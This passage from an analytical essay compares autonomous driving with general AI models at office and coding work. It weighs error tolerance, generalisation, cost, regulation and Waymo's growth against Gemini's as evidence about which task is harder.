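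Whether driving or office work is the harder test depends on how much of the work on one task carries over to the next. Suppose each nine of reliability takes one unit of work, following Karpathy's rule, and driving needs five nines, while office work needs one nine on each of 20 tasks. If developers start afresh on every task, office work takes 20 units and driving takes five. If 90 percent of the work carries over, the first office task takes one unit and the other 19 take a tenth of a unit each, for a total of 2.9, so driving is harder. The two are equal when about 79 percent carries over. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why people who disagree about how well AI generalizes will also disagree about which test is harder.

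Karpathy's comments support both sides. He told Patel that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in one sense, because it isn't a by-product of large-scale general training. Training a language model on huge amounts of text improves it at many office tasks at once, but steering a car requires separate work. But he also said that language models are still fallible and have many gaps, and he doubted that this training gives them as much general understanding as Patel had suggested.

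Driving has one goal, but it is also less narrow than it looks because there is no complete list of the situations a driver may meet. When a Tesla owner offered Brooks a ride at 75 miles an hour to show how far the technology had come, Brooks replied that good average performance does not cover the unusual cases, which were delaying deployment.

Waymo's newest taxi, the Ojai, shows why passing a driving test doesn't make a system general. ChinaTechNews reports that Waymo's self-driving system drives the car, while Google's general model, Gemini, talks to the passengers. The self-driving system can do a taxi driver's main job even though, unlike Gemini, it can't draft a letter. Gemini can answer passengers' questions, and a wrong answer about a museum's opening hours would waste an afternoon at most.

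A general system that can't learn to drive is not human-level in Brooks's sense, but a law firm could still use it to draft contracts that a lawyer checks. If the firm stops checking the drafts, its use becomes strict as well as broad. Slow progress in driving is then a better warning, because the firm needs the kind of reliability that cars took so long to reach.

### Other reasons the cars were slow

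Patel raised several explanations for the slow progress of self-driving cars that at first seem unrelated to error tolerance. Some are alternatives to it, but others describe factors that slow progress mainly because driving errors are so serious.

The need to build perception and common sense almost from nothing is a rival to error tolerance as an explanation for the slow deployment of self-driving cars, because a car that couldn't recognise a pedestrian would have been useless even if its owners had accepted many mistakes. But Karpathy's faultless ride in 2013 or 2014 suggests that perception was already good enough for ordinary streets. Much of the later work went into rare scenes, which delayed deployment mainly because a single mistake could be so serious, so from then on the limits of perception and the low tolerance for error both contributed to the delay.

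Patel also suggested that taking a current AI model into a new line of work would be like taking a self-driving car to a new city, "hard but not like a 10-year-long task". Karpathy was not convinced. Waymo's recent expansion supports the claim about cars, but it does not show that a general model can move from programming to accounting as easily.

Patel guessed that the models in cars have only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, because they must react immediately. Karpathy thought this was roughly right. This limit on size depends mostly on error tolerance, because a driver has to react quickly only when a late reaction does harm. If the car could safely wait ten seconds, it could use a large model in a data centre, much as it already gets help from remote staff. Electricity is a separate but smaller limit. An electric car at 30 miles an hour uses about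 7.5 kilowatts, so a 100-watt computer adds a little over 1 percent and a 1,000-watt computer about 13 percent.

The cost of each car is a more direct rival to error tolerance, at least in explaining why robotaxis spread slowly after they worked. In September 2026, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California with more than 2,100 cars, or at most about 24 rides per car per day. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, puts American taxi and ride-hailing trips at roughly 100 million a week. At California's rate of rides per car, Waymo would need about 590,000 cars to provide all those trips, some 160 times its present fleet.

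Waymo also has to pay for that expansion before it earns a profit. Joshua Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. General systems also need expensive hardware. Alphabet's capital spending reached $51.4 billion in the same quarter, most of it on technical infrastructure such as servers and data centres. But a server can process work for a lawyer in one city and then for a programmer in another, while a taxi can carry only one party at a time in one place.

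Part of the cost of a robotaxi comes from having to make it reliable. Karpathy attributes Waymo's early start to the number of sensors it could put on a car, and Waymo also pays for detailed maps and remote staff. If passengers and pedestrians could tolerate more errors, a cheaper car might be good enough. Even then, each car would cost far more than another session with a language model.

Regulations and local roads also slow the rollout of self-driving cars. Waymo planned to start commercial service in London in September 2026, but by the middle of that month it still had no permit (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). The need for permits largely follows from low error tolerance, since governments regulate driving because it endangers other people. The roads are a separate obstacle, because Waymo has to map and test streets in every city it enters, whereas a coding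 agent uses the same programming languages everywhere.

Errors can slow expansion even when they cause no crash. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months after incidents in May 2026. Its California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to about 288,000 in July and August, then recovered in September after freeway service resumed. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip, though summer demand may also have been weak.

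Karpathy expects AI in knowledge work to face its own legal and insurance problems, and some equivalent of the people who put traffic cones on Waymo's cars. These problems would probably be smaller where review catches most errors before they affect anyone outside the company.

### What came first and what spread

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. Five years later, Karpathy said that the coding agents he used, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, hadn't existed a year earlier. Waymo's cars were therefore doing a taxi driver's whole job on some streets more than four years before coding agents became useful. This favours the view that driving is easier, and it contradicts any simple claim that the tasks that tolerate the fewest errors are automated last.

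The order also fits Brooks's argument that a machine will master driving before any machine reaches human-level intelligence. In May 2019 he wrote that every self-driving car on public roads still carried a safety driver, and that only 400 approved people could use Waymo's service in Phoenix. He set three conditions for calling a car an autonomous taxi: no safety driver, paying passengers who choose where to go, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. Waymo met all three in Phoenix within a year and a half, but not his further demand that people be able to go anywhere a normal taxi goes.

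Counting from when the work began instead favours the view that driving is harder. Google started its project in 2009 and took 11 years to open a driverless service to the public. Language models could write short programs by about 2020, and useful coding agents followed about five years later. But the agents' developers had far more computing power and, like Levine's roboticists, better methods to start from.

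The spread of the two technologies also suggests that driving is harder. Google's Gemini app has reached a billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026), counted monthly (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Waymo gave 15 million rides in all of 2025. If its cars elsewhere are as busy as those in California, it now gives about 600,000 rides a week, or 0.6 percent of the taxi and ride-hailing trips in Mowshowitz's estimate.

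However, these figures measure different things. Someone who asks Gemini for a recipe once a month counts as a user, although the answer may replace nobody's work. Every Waymo ride replaces a driver's work, apart from occasional help from remote staff. Comparing the hours of paid work that each technology does without supervision would be fairer and would probably narrow the gap, but nobody publishes those figures.

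Mowshowitz expects the gap to close because he sees self-driving as an exponential trend in its early stages. Waymo has kept growing since then, but more slowly. Its weekly rides rose from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every six months. They passed 400,000 by February 2026, doubling about every 15 months. In California, Waymo's largest market, the September 2026 total was 50 percent higher than a year before, a doubling about every 20 months. Gemini's monthly users grew by about 54 percent over a similar period. Waymo's growth in California is therefore no longer much faster than Gemini's, though its new cities may raise the national rate.

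The overall history fits the third answer best. A specialised system mastered the narrow job with low error tolerance first, while general systems spread much further because people could use them for many jobs with higher error tolerance. Neither fact shows how well a general system would drive.

A direct test would put a general model in control of a car, first in simulation and then on the road with a safety driver, and give it no more practice than a human learner gets. The developers would record whether each error came from misunderstanding the scene, reacting too slowly or making a rare slip in a situation the model usually handled. Frequent misunderstandings would show that the model lacked a skill most adults can learn, which would support Brooks and Bouchard. If nearly all the errors were rare slips, the model would have the skill but not the reliability, and its failure at driving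 would be much weaker evidence about how it would perform at work that people review.
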